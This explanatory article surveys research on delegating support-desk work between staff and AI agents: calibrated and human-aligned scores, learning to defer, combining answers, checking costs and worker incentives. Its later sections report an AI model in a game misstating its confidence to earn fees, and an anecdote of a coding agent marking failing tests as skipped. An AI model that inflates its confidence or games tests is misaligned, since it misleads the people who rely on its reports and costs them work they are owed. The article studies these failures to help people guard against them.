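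The method needs past cases with known answers, and decisions that a few rules can describe. It might suit refund requests but would be hard to apply to writing replies. Steering people by changing the order they see things in also raises the question of whether they should know about it, particularly if the estimates behind the steering could be wrong.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

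Showing accurate numbers for both sides may still lead to bad decisions. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) explains how this can happen with perfectly calibrated scores.

Suppose that only some of 100 refund requests come from customers who are owed a refund. The agent reads only the written request, and gives a 60% chance that a refund is due if the request is detailed and 40% if it is brief. The employee also sees the call log, and is more confident that a refund is due if the customer telephoned before writing. Many honest callers explain everything on the phone and then send only a brief request. The table shows how many refunds are due.

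| | Agent gives 40% (brief request) | Agent gives 60% (detailed request) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee doubtful (no call) | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Employee confident (customer called) | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The agent is calibrated, because refunds are due for 20 of the 50 brief requests (40%) and 30 of the 50 detailed ones (60%). The employee's confidence is informative too, since refunds are due for 60% of the callers and 43% of the others. The best policy grants brief requests from callers, of which 16 of 20 are due a refund, and detailed requests from the others, of which 22 of 30 are. It refuses the rest. This gives 38 correct grants and 38 correct refusals, for a total of 76 correct decisions out of 100.

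To follow that policy, a confident employee would have to grant the refund when the agent gives 40% and refuse it when the agent gives 60%, which no sensible person would do. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who would grant a refund at given levels of confidence would also grant it if either level were higher. Such an employee does best by refusing only when both she and the agent are doubtful, which gives 72 correct decisions.

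They propose calibrating the agent's score separately for each level of the employee's confidence. When she is doubtful, the display would show 13% for a brief request and 73% for a detailed one. When she is confident, it would show 80% for a brief request and 40% for a detailed one. She can then grant every request that scores above 50% and get all 76 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores human-aligned if the true chance never falls when the displayed score or the person's confidence rises. They prove that calibrating the scores within each level of confidence achieves this. They also prove that, if a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an alignment error of *α* still allows a sensible policy whose expected result is at most 2.5 × *α* below the best possible.

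The method needs a lot of data. Three levels of employee confidence and eight bands of scores make 24 groups, and the desk needs enough graded requests in each. The employee also has to state her confidence before the score appears, because the system uses it to choose which number to show.

Existing data give the theory some support. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. The scores were closest to aligned on the city task, the only one on which people with the AI outperformed the AI alone. But there were only four tasks, and they differed in many other ways.

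Two years later, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this directly with a card game. People saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could guess again. The probabilities were calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which 21 cards people saw.

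When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Alignment may not explain all of this difference, because the AI also disagreed less often with people in the worst-aligned group, which gave them fewer chances to notice a mistake.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test of the remedy. Its members saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group but got corrected probabilities, which the researchers had calculated from the games of 302 other people. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the best guess about 2 points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong when their first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves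 that perfect alignment allows more efficient learning of the best policy, which is a theoretical reason to expect more from the method over time.

Two points is a small gain for so much data, at least in a card game. An easier option for the desk in the example would be to give the agent access to the call log.

### Answering first and pausing

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's affects how much they rely on it, even if the system makes no use of their confidence. Ma and colleagues describe this as one of several ways to make people think harder, including deliberately slowing the AI down and giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low. These methods generally make people rely on the AI less. That helps if they were accepting too many wrong answers, but it also leads them to reject some right ones.

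People who already have an answer tend to keep it if they are confident in it. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Relying on confidence in this way is useful only to the extent that the confidence is justified.

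Some invented but plausible numbers show when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose that a one-minute pause before staff see a draft lowers their acceptance of wrong drafts from 60% to 40%, and of right drafts from 90% to 80%. They resolve 60% of the tickets whose drafts they reject. For each wrong draft, the pause then adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 successes, and for each right draft it loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. With an agent that is right with probability *a*, the change per ticket is

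gain from pausing = 0.12 × (1 − *a*) − 0.04 × *a*

This is positive only if *a* is below 0.75. At 70%, pausing on all 100 tickets adds 0.8 successes, worth $24 if each success is worth $30. The pauses take 100 minutes, which cost $50 if staff cost $30 an hour, so the desk loses $26.

The same pause is worth its cost if staff use it only on the 50 billing tickets, where the agent is right 45% of the time. It then adds 2.4 successes worth $72 and costs $25. On the 50 account tickets, where the agent is right 95% of the time, it would reduce successes by 1.6 and cost another $25. According to Ma and colleagues, studies that used the AI's confidence to decide where people should slow down or doubt it have had mixed results at best. They attribute this to people's poor knowledge of their own chances of being right and to designs that ignore those chances. A pause triggered by low confidence also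 can't catch the errors an AI makes with high confidence.

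## Letting a rule or an algorithm assign the tasks

Scores, explanations and pauses all leave the final choice with a person. A desk can instead let a fixed rule or a program decide who answers each ticket.

One reason to let a rule or an algorithm assign the tasks is that people find it hard to judge an AI on one kind of task without thinking of another. In an experiment reported in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people played a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need. They had a simple rule of thumb for one crop and had to work out the harder one themselves. They could delegate either prediction to an AI.

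People delegated fewer predictions for the easy crop when the AI made systematic errors on the hard one, even though the crops were unrelated and the AI's predictions for the easy crop were the best possible. They could also become more willing to delegate predictions for the hard crop when the AI erred on the easy one instead. A program that uses a separate success rate for each crop avoids both mistakes.

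### A confidence threshold

The simplest rule uses only the AI's confidence. The lead picks a threshold, say 70%. The AI answers every ticket on which its confidence is at least that high, and the staff answer the rest.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in the revised version of their paper, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that a rule of this kind would have raised students' accuracy on visual puzzles by nine points. The gain would have come from accepting more of the AI's right answers. The rule would have accepted 95.0% of them, far more than the students did, but recovered from only 31.2% of the AI's errors, slightly fewer than the students did. These figures were calculated from answers the students had already given, so nobody knows how they would have worked under the rule.

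Such a threshold is flawed because it ignores *h*. It sends a ticket on which the agent scores 75% to the agent even if the staff would get it right 95% of the time, and it sends one on which the agent scores 60% to the staff even if they would almost certainly fail.

### Comparing both chances on every ticket

Learning to defer replaces the fixed threshold with an estimate of the person's chance on the same task. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel gave the method its name in 2018. The best rule, as Nalisnick and colleagues present it, is to

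send the task to the person when P(person correct | task) > P(AI correct | task)

This is the delegation rule for equal costs, applied to one task at a time. The program that applies it is an assigner, which researchers usually call a rejector. The table compares the rule with a threshold of 0.70 on five tickets.

| Ticket | Agent's chance | Staff's chance | Threshold sends it to | Learning to defer sends it to |
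|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 0.95 | 0.90 | Agent | Agent |
| Refund under a written rule | 0.80 | 0.65 | Agent | Agent |
| Complaint about a phone call | 0.75 | 0.95 | Agent | Staff |
| Tax on a foreign invoice | 0.60 | 0.35 | Staff | Agent |
| Double charge | 0.40 | 0.70 | Staff | Staff |

With the threshold, the team can expect 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.35 + 0.70 = 3.55 successes. The staff would get the same result by answering all five tickets themselves, and the agent alone would get 3.50. Learning to defer gives 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.70 = 4.00.

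Moving the threshold to anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60 improves the result to 3.80, the best a threshold can give. Reaching 4.00 would require sending the complaint to the staff and the tax question to the agent, which no threshold can do because the agent is more confident about the complaint.

If the staff have time for only one ticket, they should take the double charge, where they add 0.30 successes, rather than the complaint, where they add 0.20.

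To estimate the staff's chances of success, the desk needs the text of past tickets, a person's reply to each, and a grade for that reply. It needs grades for the agent's replies too. The staff also have to answer a sample of the tickets that normally go to the agent, because selective records are as misleading about the staff as about the agent.

In the original form of the method, developers train the AI and the assigner together to minimise the team's mistakes. Training works by making tiny adjustments and keeping those that help. But a tiny adjustment usually moves no ticket from one side to the other, so the number of mistakes stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust next. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother penalty that changes a little with every adjustment. The lowest penalty must also give the best assignments, and much of the research on learning to defer consists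 of finding penalties with this property.

Training the AI and the assigner together doesn't penalize the AI for mistakes it would have made on tasks that go to a person, so the training doesn't push the AI to improve on such tasks. A desk that rents a finished agent avoids this because it trains only the assigner. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the assigner the AI's own confidence as an input, which most systems don't do. Without that input, the assigner has to learn which tasks the AI does well.

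A real desk has many staff with different strengths, and they come and go. With several people, the rule sends each ticket to whoever has the highest estimated chance of success. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extended the method to several people, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) developed it further. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) deals with people the system was not trained on. It uses meta-learning, training the system on many people so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples.

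### What the assigner has to know

An average can mislead an assigner about the staff, just as it can mislead a team lead about the agent. Suppose the agent resolves 70% of all invoice queries, while an employee resolves 90% of those from businesses and 40% of those from private customers. If the two kinds are equally common, her average is 65%, and an assigner that uses only that average will never send her the business queries.

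Nalisnick and colleagues prove in general that an assigner whose estimates are calibrated within its own groups of tasks makes the fewest possible mistakes if and only if those groups separate the tasks on which the person is better from those on which the AI is better. The groups can otherwise be coarse.

The more specialised a person's skill, the more finely the assigner has to group the tasks. Nalisnick and colleagues note that an assigner might learn so much of what the person knows that the team no longer needs her. That seems likely only for some kinds of knowledge. For example, a program can learn from her record that she is good at reading handwritten forms even if it can't read them itself.

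A harder problem arises when the person uses information the assigner can't see. Take 100 billing tickets that look alike, of which the agent would resolve 70. The employee has spoken by phone to 40 of these customers and would resolve 95% of their tickets. She would resolve half of the other 60. Her average is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.68

The assigner correctly estimates her success rate at 68%, compares it with the agent's 70%, and sends all the tickets to the agent. If it had a record of the calls, it would give her those 40 tickets, and the team would resolve 38 + 42 = 80. More training data wouldn't help, because nothing in the tickets separates those 40 from the other 60. The assigner can do no better than use her average across tickets it can't tell apart, and this does no harm only if the hidden information never changes who is better.

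Besides recording phone calls in the ticket, the desk could let staff claim a ticket before the assigner acts. People are often poor judges of their own ability, but they can more easily get facts about a ticket right, such as whether they spoke to the customer yesterday.

### Combining answers instead of choosing one

When the person has a lot of information that the system lacks, Nalisnick and colleagues think it is more natural to combine their answers than to choose one of them to answer. The employee's phone call then affects the result through her answer, even if no program has a record of it.

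They examine a method by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers that treats the person's answer as a piece of evidence and updates the AI's probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that a refund is due, and the employee says it isn't. Her record shows that she says this about 30% of requests where a refund is due and 80% of those where it isn't. Then

odds that a refund is due = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.8) = 0.56

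which is a probability of 36%, so the desk refuses. The obvious cost is that she has to answer every request, so the desk saves none of her time.

The formula also assumes that, among requests with the same correct outcome, her answer is unrelated to the agent's score. If the same sentence misleads them both, the formula counts it twice. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the method on photographs, using 28,997 answers from 145 people and an AI's classifications of the same photographs. The best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined result. It did in a second test, on skin lesions, where the AI was given only the image and a simulated person was given only details such as the patient's age.

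Without that kind of independence, no formula is safe on every set of tasks. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer does worse than the least accurate party on some set of tasks, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party.

An invented set of 100 refund requests shows how this can happen. The table gives the number of refunds due.

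| | Agent gives 30% | Agent gives 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives 30% | 15 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Employee gives 80% | 0 of 10 | 40 of 40 |

Both are calibrated. For example, of the 50 requests to which the agent gives 80%, 40 are due a refund. Each would decide 75 of the 100 correctly alone. If the desk follows whichever is more confident, it grants the refund every time they disagree, because one gives an 80% chance that a refund is due and the other a 70% chance that it isn't. The desk is wrong all 20 times, so it gets 65 requests right, ten fewer than either would alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives a 55% chance that a refund is due in those cases and leads to the same 20 mistakes.

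Refusing every request they disagree on would get 85 right. But the desk can learn this only from records of both their answers to the same requests, and the rule would fail on some other set of requests.

The theorem allows one exception. A calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always right, so following it is safe. Very high confidence is not enough, because a score that is accurate on average may be far too high when the other party disagrees. In the table, the agent's 80% probability is really 0% whenever the employee doubts it. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decisions and letting the other override only obvious mistakes, such as a reply addressed to the wrong customer.

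The result is about the worst case and doesn't show that bad sets of tasks are common. A desk might average two probabilities for years without harm. But the result does show that the desk can't tell from calibration alone whether its rule is safe. To know that, it needs the two parties' errors to be independent, or it needs data on how their answers and the outcomes vary jointly, which learning to defer also requires.

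### When the AI hands work to people

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared delegation from people to an AI with delegation from the AI to people. Participants sorted 100 photographs, choosing from ten categories for each. The AI, an image classifier from Google, got 77 right. One group worked alone. Another knew the AI's accuracy and could delegate any photograph to it. For a third group, the AI kept the photographs on which its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and sent the others to the person.

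| Who did the work | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could delegate to people | 87.0% |

Being able to delegate tasks to the AI raised people's accuracy by about two points, which could be chance, and they were still less accurate than the AI alone. The AI's accuracy rose by ten points when it delegated tasks to people, even though they were on average less accurate than it was. Only three of the 146 people in that group would have lowered the AI's accuracy.

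The AI's rule was a fixed threshold, which has the flaw described above, but it left little room for improvement. Perfect assignment, with each photograph going to the person or the AI whenever either would get it right, would have reached 89.9%. So the average person could solve about 13 of the 23 photographs the AI got wrong, and the threshold gained a net ten of those 13. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its errors, and people were often right when its confidence was low. A threshold would gain much less if the same tasks were hard for both people and the AI.

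Fügener and colleagues constructed the AI's delegation after the experiment. People in the third group sorted all 100 photographs, and the researchers then used their answers only where the AI was unsure. Nobody spent an hour sorting only hard photographs, which might have tired or discouraged them.

A second experiment, with 453 people, tested why people had delegated so badly. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Some could delegate freely, some were advised to delegate unless their certainty was 4, and the rest had that rule enforced by a program. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points over free choice. Advice raised it by 1.9 points, but that difference could be due to chance. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

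Assigning the photographs by rule therefore helped little when the rule still depended on people's own certainty. Their ratings did have some value. In the group that delegated freely, people were right on 87% of the photographs they kept with a certainty of 4, and on 43% of those they kept with a certainty of 1. But in the first experiment, among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could sort correctly, people delegated the hardest no more often than the rest.

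The larger gain came from using the AI's confidence. This AI's average confidence on the photographs was 76.9%, close to its actual accuracy of 77%. The same rule would leave too many tasks with a language model that overestimates its chances of being right, so a desk would have to correct the model's confidence scores first.

Some evidence suggests that people don't mind receiving work from an AI. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments with human participants, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI improved people's performance and their satisfaction with the task.

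Assigning control over time is harder than sorting photographs, because each handover can cause trouble. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained a program to choose between a human driver and an automated one. The program steps in only when the car breaks a limit, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles, and it learns to choose drivers so that it doesn't need to step in. When one driver was clearly better, the program learned to prefer that driver. When the two were closer, the team sometimes did much better than either driver alone. The tests were all simulated, so they don't show how a real driver would respond to having control taken away.

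### Setting the boundary in advance

People can also decide beforehand where the AI may act alone. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this on content moderation, where there are too many comments for people to review each one. A moderator searches for a keyword, looks at how the AI classifies comments that contain it, and adds the keyword to a list if the AI seems reliable on those comments. The AI then reports a comment only if it contains a listed keyword and the AI predicts it is toxic.

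The 240 participants were online workers, not professional moderators. Some wrote rules for the AI, and others wrote the kind of rule moderators already use, which reports every comment containing a given word. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the AI's training data, and half with Reddit comments.

The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, the AI was more precise within the boundaries people had set than without them. This combination also beat the keyword-only rules on Wikipedia, achieving complementary performance, but not on Reddit, where the AI was too weak for good boundaries to compensate.

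Toxic comments outside the boundary don't lower precision. Lai and colleagues also rewarded participants for covering many comments, and they argue that volunteer moderators already ignore most of what their rules miss. A support desk can't ignore a ticket, so staff would have to handle everything outside the boundary.

Under conditional delegation, the lead might let the agent answer any ticket about passwords or addresses and nothing else. This is cruder than learning to defer, but it needs far less data, and she can read the whole rule. She can also use knowledge that isn't in any record, such as a change to the refund policy that starts next week.

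### Control, responsibility and drift

Some people object to automatic assignment even when it works. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research in which people who published text ghostwritten by an AI felt less ownership of it, and suggests that delegation can take some of the value out of an activity even when the result is good. An assigner based only on success rates won't account for this loss. The desk can account for it by favoring staff when assigning the work they want to keep, or by letting them choose the boundary between their work and the AI's. Some people will still object because neither option gives them a say over each ticket.

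Loss of skill is a more practical worry, especially for new staff, who would normally learn on routine tickets. The desk can keep staff in practice by sending them a random share of these tickets. Suppose the agent resolves 95% of password resets and the staff 90%. Sending staff 50 of every 1,000 resets would mean 2.5 fewer resolved on average and would take up staff time, but it would also supply the graded replies that the assigner needs.

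Responsibility becomes less clear when a program assigns the work. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the staff can say they never saw the request, and the lead can say she didn't assign it. Wang and colleagues say that in fields such as healthcare and aviation, people must keep the final decision. At a support desk, it may be enough to make one person responsible for the rule and to record both estimated chances of success for every ticket. A reviewer can then tell a sensible assignment that turned out badly from one based on a poor estimate.

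That reply doesn't work where the law or a profession requires a person to decide every case. An assigner can still help there by deciding which cases get more of the person's time. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that people could use an AI's probabilities to see which recommendations need closer scrutiny, while still making the decisions themselves.

The most serious technical objection is that success rates change after training. Lai and colleagues' AI for detecting toxic comments had an F1 score of about 0.8 on Wikipedia comments and 0.6 on Reddit. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of toxic comments found.) Even when the AI reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, just 58% of its reports on Reddit were correct. The researchers also tried a version of the AI in a real Reddit community, whose moderators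 asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

A desk can watch for such changes by grading a random sample every week. If the agent's success rate on account tickets falls from 95% to 80%, the expected failures in a sample of 50 rise from two or three to ten, which the lead will notice. If its rate on other tickets falls from 70% to 65%, they rise only from 15 to 17 or 18, which could easily be chance. A small drop also does little damage. If the agent was at least as good as the staff before it lost five points, leaving the tickets with it means at most five fewer successes per 100 than giving them to the staff.

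Staff also change, and an assigner that has learned one experienced employee's strengths will keep sending her kind of ticket to her replacement, who may not be able to handle it. If developers trained the AI together with the assigner, the AI may be weak on those same tickets because it never had to answer them.

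## When checking takes effort and interests differ

An assigner decides who answers each ticket, but the agent's answer doesn't have to be final. A member of staff can check it and redo the ticket if she finds a mistake. If the checking is good enough, a desk can delegate to an agent that is less accurate than its staff and still resolve more tickets. But checking takes effort, and the person who checks isn't always the one who benefits.

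Huang and colleagues add checking to the delegation rule with a single term. Let *c* be the probability that the worker catches an error by the AI. When she catches one, she does the task again herself, so

success with delegation = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *h*

In their main example, where *a* = 0.65 and *h* = 0.75, the result of delegating without checking is 0.65. If she catches half the errors, it is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.78, which is better than she would do alone. Delegating and working by hand give the same success rate when

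*c* = (*h* − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) × *h*) = 0.10 / 0.2625 = 0.38

If only success matters, a worker who catches 30% of the AI's errors should keep her tasks and one who catches 50% should delegate them, even though *a* and *h* are the same for both.

The formula assumes that she never rejects correct work. Suppose she rejects 20% of the AI's correct answers and gets a quarter of those wrong when she redoes them. That lowers the result by about 3 points, from 0.78 to just under 0.75, so delegating no longer helps. The formula also assumes that she does as well on tasks the AI got wrong as on any others. If she solves only half of those, the result is 0.74. Both assumptions overstate the benefit of delegating, given how often people in the experiments above rejected good advice.

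### Similar workers, different choices

A worker also considers her own effort. In this example, the threshold for delegating without checking was an effort cost of 1.4 per task. Checking with full effort has an effort cost of 1, additional checking finds fewer and fewer new errors, and she has to redo any task in which she finds an error. A success is worth 26 to the employer and 14 to her, and the employer bears 30% of her effort costs.

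The table applies these assumptions to four workers who each succeed on 75% of tasks by hand. The gains are per task, compared with working by hand.

| Effort cost of doing the task | AI errors she could catch with full effort | Her best choice | Success rate | Her gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | Delegate without checking | 65% | 0.60 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 50% | Delegate and catch 42% | 76% | 1.13 | 0.56 |
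| 1 | 40% | Do the task herself | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 42% | Delegate and catch 36% | 74% | 0.02 | −0.14 |

The last two workers are almost equally good at checking, yet one does every task herself and the other delegates every task. As a worker's checking skill rises, delegating with checks gradually becomes more attractive. Once it is even slightly better than working by hand, she delegates all her tasks, because her payoff is still linear in the share she delegates.

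The change from blind delegation to checking is more gradual in this example, because a worker who is barely skilled enough for checking to be worthwhile will check very little. That change also becomes abrupt if a light check reveals almost no mistakes, as when someone has to understand a whole contract before she can spot any mistake in it.

Huang and colleagues call the first worker's choice rational over-delegation. By delegating, she gives up 1.4 in expected success and saves 2 in effort, while her employer gives up 2.6 and saves 0.6. Whether she relies on the AI too much therefore depends on whose payoff we judge by. She already knows exactly how good the AI is, so a lead who explained its success rate to her again would not change her choice.

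Near a worker's threshold, her choice hardly matters to her but can matter a lot to her employer. Suppose two workers both check too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. For one, a task takes 1.39 in effort, so she does it herself. For the other, it takes 1.41, so she delegates it. Neither would mind much making the opposite choice, but the employer loses about 2.2 per task when the second worker delegates.

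A better AI can make things worse for the employer in the same way. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker is better off delegating blindly once her effort cost exceeds 0.7, rather than 1.4. A poor checker with an effort cost of 1 therefore stops doing the work herself. Her success rate drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 1.0 per task.

Overestimating the AI adds to these losses. If the AI is still right 65% of the time but the same worker believes it is right 70% of the time, she delegates anyway, and the employer loses 2.3. Workers who overestimate the AI also check less, because they expect to find fewer errors. Underestimating the AI can protect the employer. The first worker in the table would do her tasks herself if she thought the AI was right only 60% of the time, which would save the employer 2.0 per task. But the same mistake would keep some good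 checkers working by hand when delegating would benefit both them and the employer.

These numbers come from an invented example. Huang and colleagues also show how to set the model's values from real data, using one clinician's readings of chest X-rays in 38 cases. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's output. The AI was right in 36.8%. The clinician's average time per case fell by about a third with the AI.

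By the formula, this clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors and would have had to catch 28% to do as well with the AI as without it. The 9% estimate is fragile because it rests on a single case. The accuracy percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 correct cases, and the clinician and the AI together got only one more case right than the AI alone. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

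An employer that can observe checking can respond by paying for it directly. In the model, a small payment for each unit of checking effort leads more workers to check and leaves fewer whose delegation harms the employer. Training can also help, and in the model, teaching people to check better is usually more useful than teaching them to do the task faster. But when a deadline leaves no time to do the task by hand, someone who is bad at checking will delegate blindly even if she would rather not.

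The employer could also verify the finished work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, a 2026 paper, models an employer who cannot see which AI model a worker used or how much effort she put in. A small cost of verification does not change the contract the employer should offer, but a large one can make an AI model not worth using. An employer may therefore prefer a model whose output is cheaper to verify. The employer could save money by verifying only some of the work, but a worker who expects few inspections has less reason to keep to the agreement.

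### An AI that gains from being used

Like the worker and the employer, an AI's provider may have interests of its own. If it charges for each task, for example, it may gain when people delegate more. Earlier sections dealt with confidence scores that are wrong by accident, but *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI that has an accurate estimate of its chance of success and benefits from misstating it.

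Their game has two rounds, with one task in each. The user can do the task herself, which always works, earns her 1 and costs 0.50 in effort. Or she can pay the AI 0.10 to try it. In their experiments, the AI succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It knows which kind it faces and reports either high or low confidence. The user should delegate if she thinks its chance of success is above

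1 − (0.50 − 0.10) / 1 = 0.60

This is the earlier threshold for unequal costs, with *h* = 1. An honest AI always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user doesn't know which type she has. She also doesn't know whether the AI is able, in which case 80% of tasks are easy for it, or less able, in which case 20% are. She sees whether the AI succeeded only if she delegates.

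Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic AIs cannot be an equilibrium. If the user believes that every report is honest, she will blame bad luck for any failure after a high-confidence report, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An AI with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation when it fails. Because there is no penalty for bluffing, the AI will bluff, which makes the user's belief false.

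If the user expects some bluffing, a failure can damage the AI's reputation, so a strategic AI has to weigh its current fee against future fees. When its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task.

Suppose half of the AIs are honest and half of all tasks are easy. Out of 100 tasks, if every AI reported honestly, the user would delegate the 50 easy ones and gain 0.25 on each compared with doing it herself, or 12.5 in total. The strategic AIs have 25 hard tasks between them. If they bluff on all of them, she delegates those too and loses 0.45 on each, which takes away 11.25 of the 12.5. She should still delegate whenever the AI reports high confidence, because 62% of those tasks succeed, though the AIs report 85%.

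### What a language model did in the game

To test this, Arghal and colleagues gave the AI's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not come from ignorance. They varied how much the user trusted it and how much the first round counted, and collected 3,999 valid reports. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

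The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In cases where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed only 72% of the time. It may have underestimated how often the user would accept a high report. The payoffs it wrote down before reporting implied a 68% chance of acceptance, although she would always accept. A model that predicted users better might bluff more.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated that, because of this behaviour, a user who believes every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest AI. They divided this loss into a part that a wary user could avoid and a part that no user could avoid.

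In the example with 100 tasks, if the strategic AIs bluff on 56% of their 25 hard tasks, the user wrongly delegates 14 tasks and loses 6.3 of her 12.5. She can't avoid this loss even if she knows the exact rate of bluffing. With this much bluffing, a high report is right 70% of the time, so she should still act on it, but she can't tell which 14 reports are false.

The avoidable part appears when the AI is bad enough that the user should stop listening to it. Suppose every AI is strategic and 80 of the 100 tasks are hard. A trusting user delegates the 20 easy tasks and about 45 hard ones, and ends up 15 worse off than she would be without an AI. A wary user avoids that loss by doing everything herself, but she also misses the gain of 5 that an honest AI would have given her.

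Across all the cases, 71% of the loss was unavoidable, so a wary user could have recovered about 20 of the 68 points lost. To do so, she would have to know how often the AI bluffs and correctly estimate how many AIs are honest and how many are able. A wary user who gets these estimates wrong can do worse than a trusting one. This happened when every AI was strategic, more than 73% of them were able, and the wary user knew the bluffing rate but underestimated the AIs' ability.

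The 68% estimate depends partly on the assumption that strategic AIs bluff on every hard task in the second round, because the experiment measured the model's reports only in the first. In the example, bluffing at the measured rate eliminates about half of the gains, and bluffing at the assumed rate eliminates 90%. With differently worded instructions, the model bluffed on up to 86% of hard tasks, and the estimated loss rose as high as 85%.

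### From the game to a deployed agent

The instructions in this experiment told the model that it was strategic, that its report need not be true and that it earned money only when the user delegated. The result shows that a language model can follow such an incentive skilfully enough to do damage, though not that the agents companies sell have this incentive. Arghal and colleagues point out that it can arise unintentionally, since training on users' approval can also produce manipulative or flattering behaviour, but they did not test for that here.

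In a test on real tasks, the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions, once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game, without knowing its true chance of success.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
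| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19, mostly because accuracy fell, and Arghal and colleagues cannot explain that drop. The third row shows a more serious problem for someone deciding what to delegate, which is that the model's confidence was only half as good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones inside the game. A desk that graded replies could correct for the overconfidence but not for this loss.

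A support desk also has defences that the game leaves out. The user in the game encounters the AI twice and learns nothing about tasks she keeps. The lead sees thousands of replies and can rely on her own graded log rather than the agent's reports. That log can include tests on tickets she would normally keep. These defences work best on short tasks with a clear result, because bluffing is harder to detect when a failure goes unnoticed for weeks.

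### Failures that nobody notices

Newer agents often work for hours and return finished work, such as a program or a report. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check such work. They gave 36 participants Python programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that failed the checks people would normally run before accepting code, or had a silent defect that passed them.

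Participants readily found defects that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks. Others never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, or saw the evidence and misread it. So *c* depends on how the AI fails as well as on the worker.

Suppose an agent completes 65 of 100 tasks correctly, fails visibly on 20 and fails silently on 15. A worker with *h* = 0.75 who catches every visible failure but no silent ones raises the total to 65 + 20 × 0.75 = 80. If a new version of the agent turns its visible failures into silent ones, the total falls to 65, although the agent's success rate hasn't changed. In a very similar case, a programmer complained on Reddit that an agent asked to make failing tests pass had marked them to be skipped.

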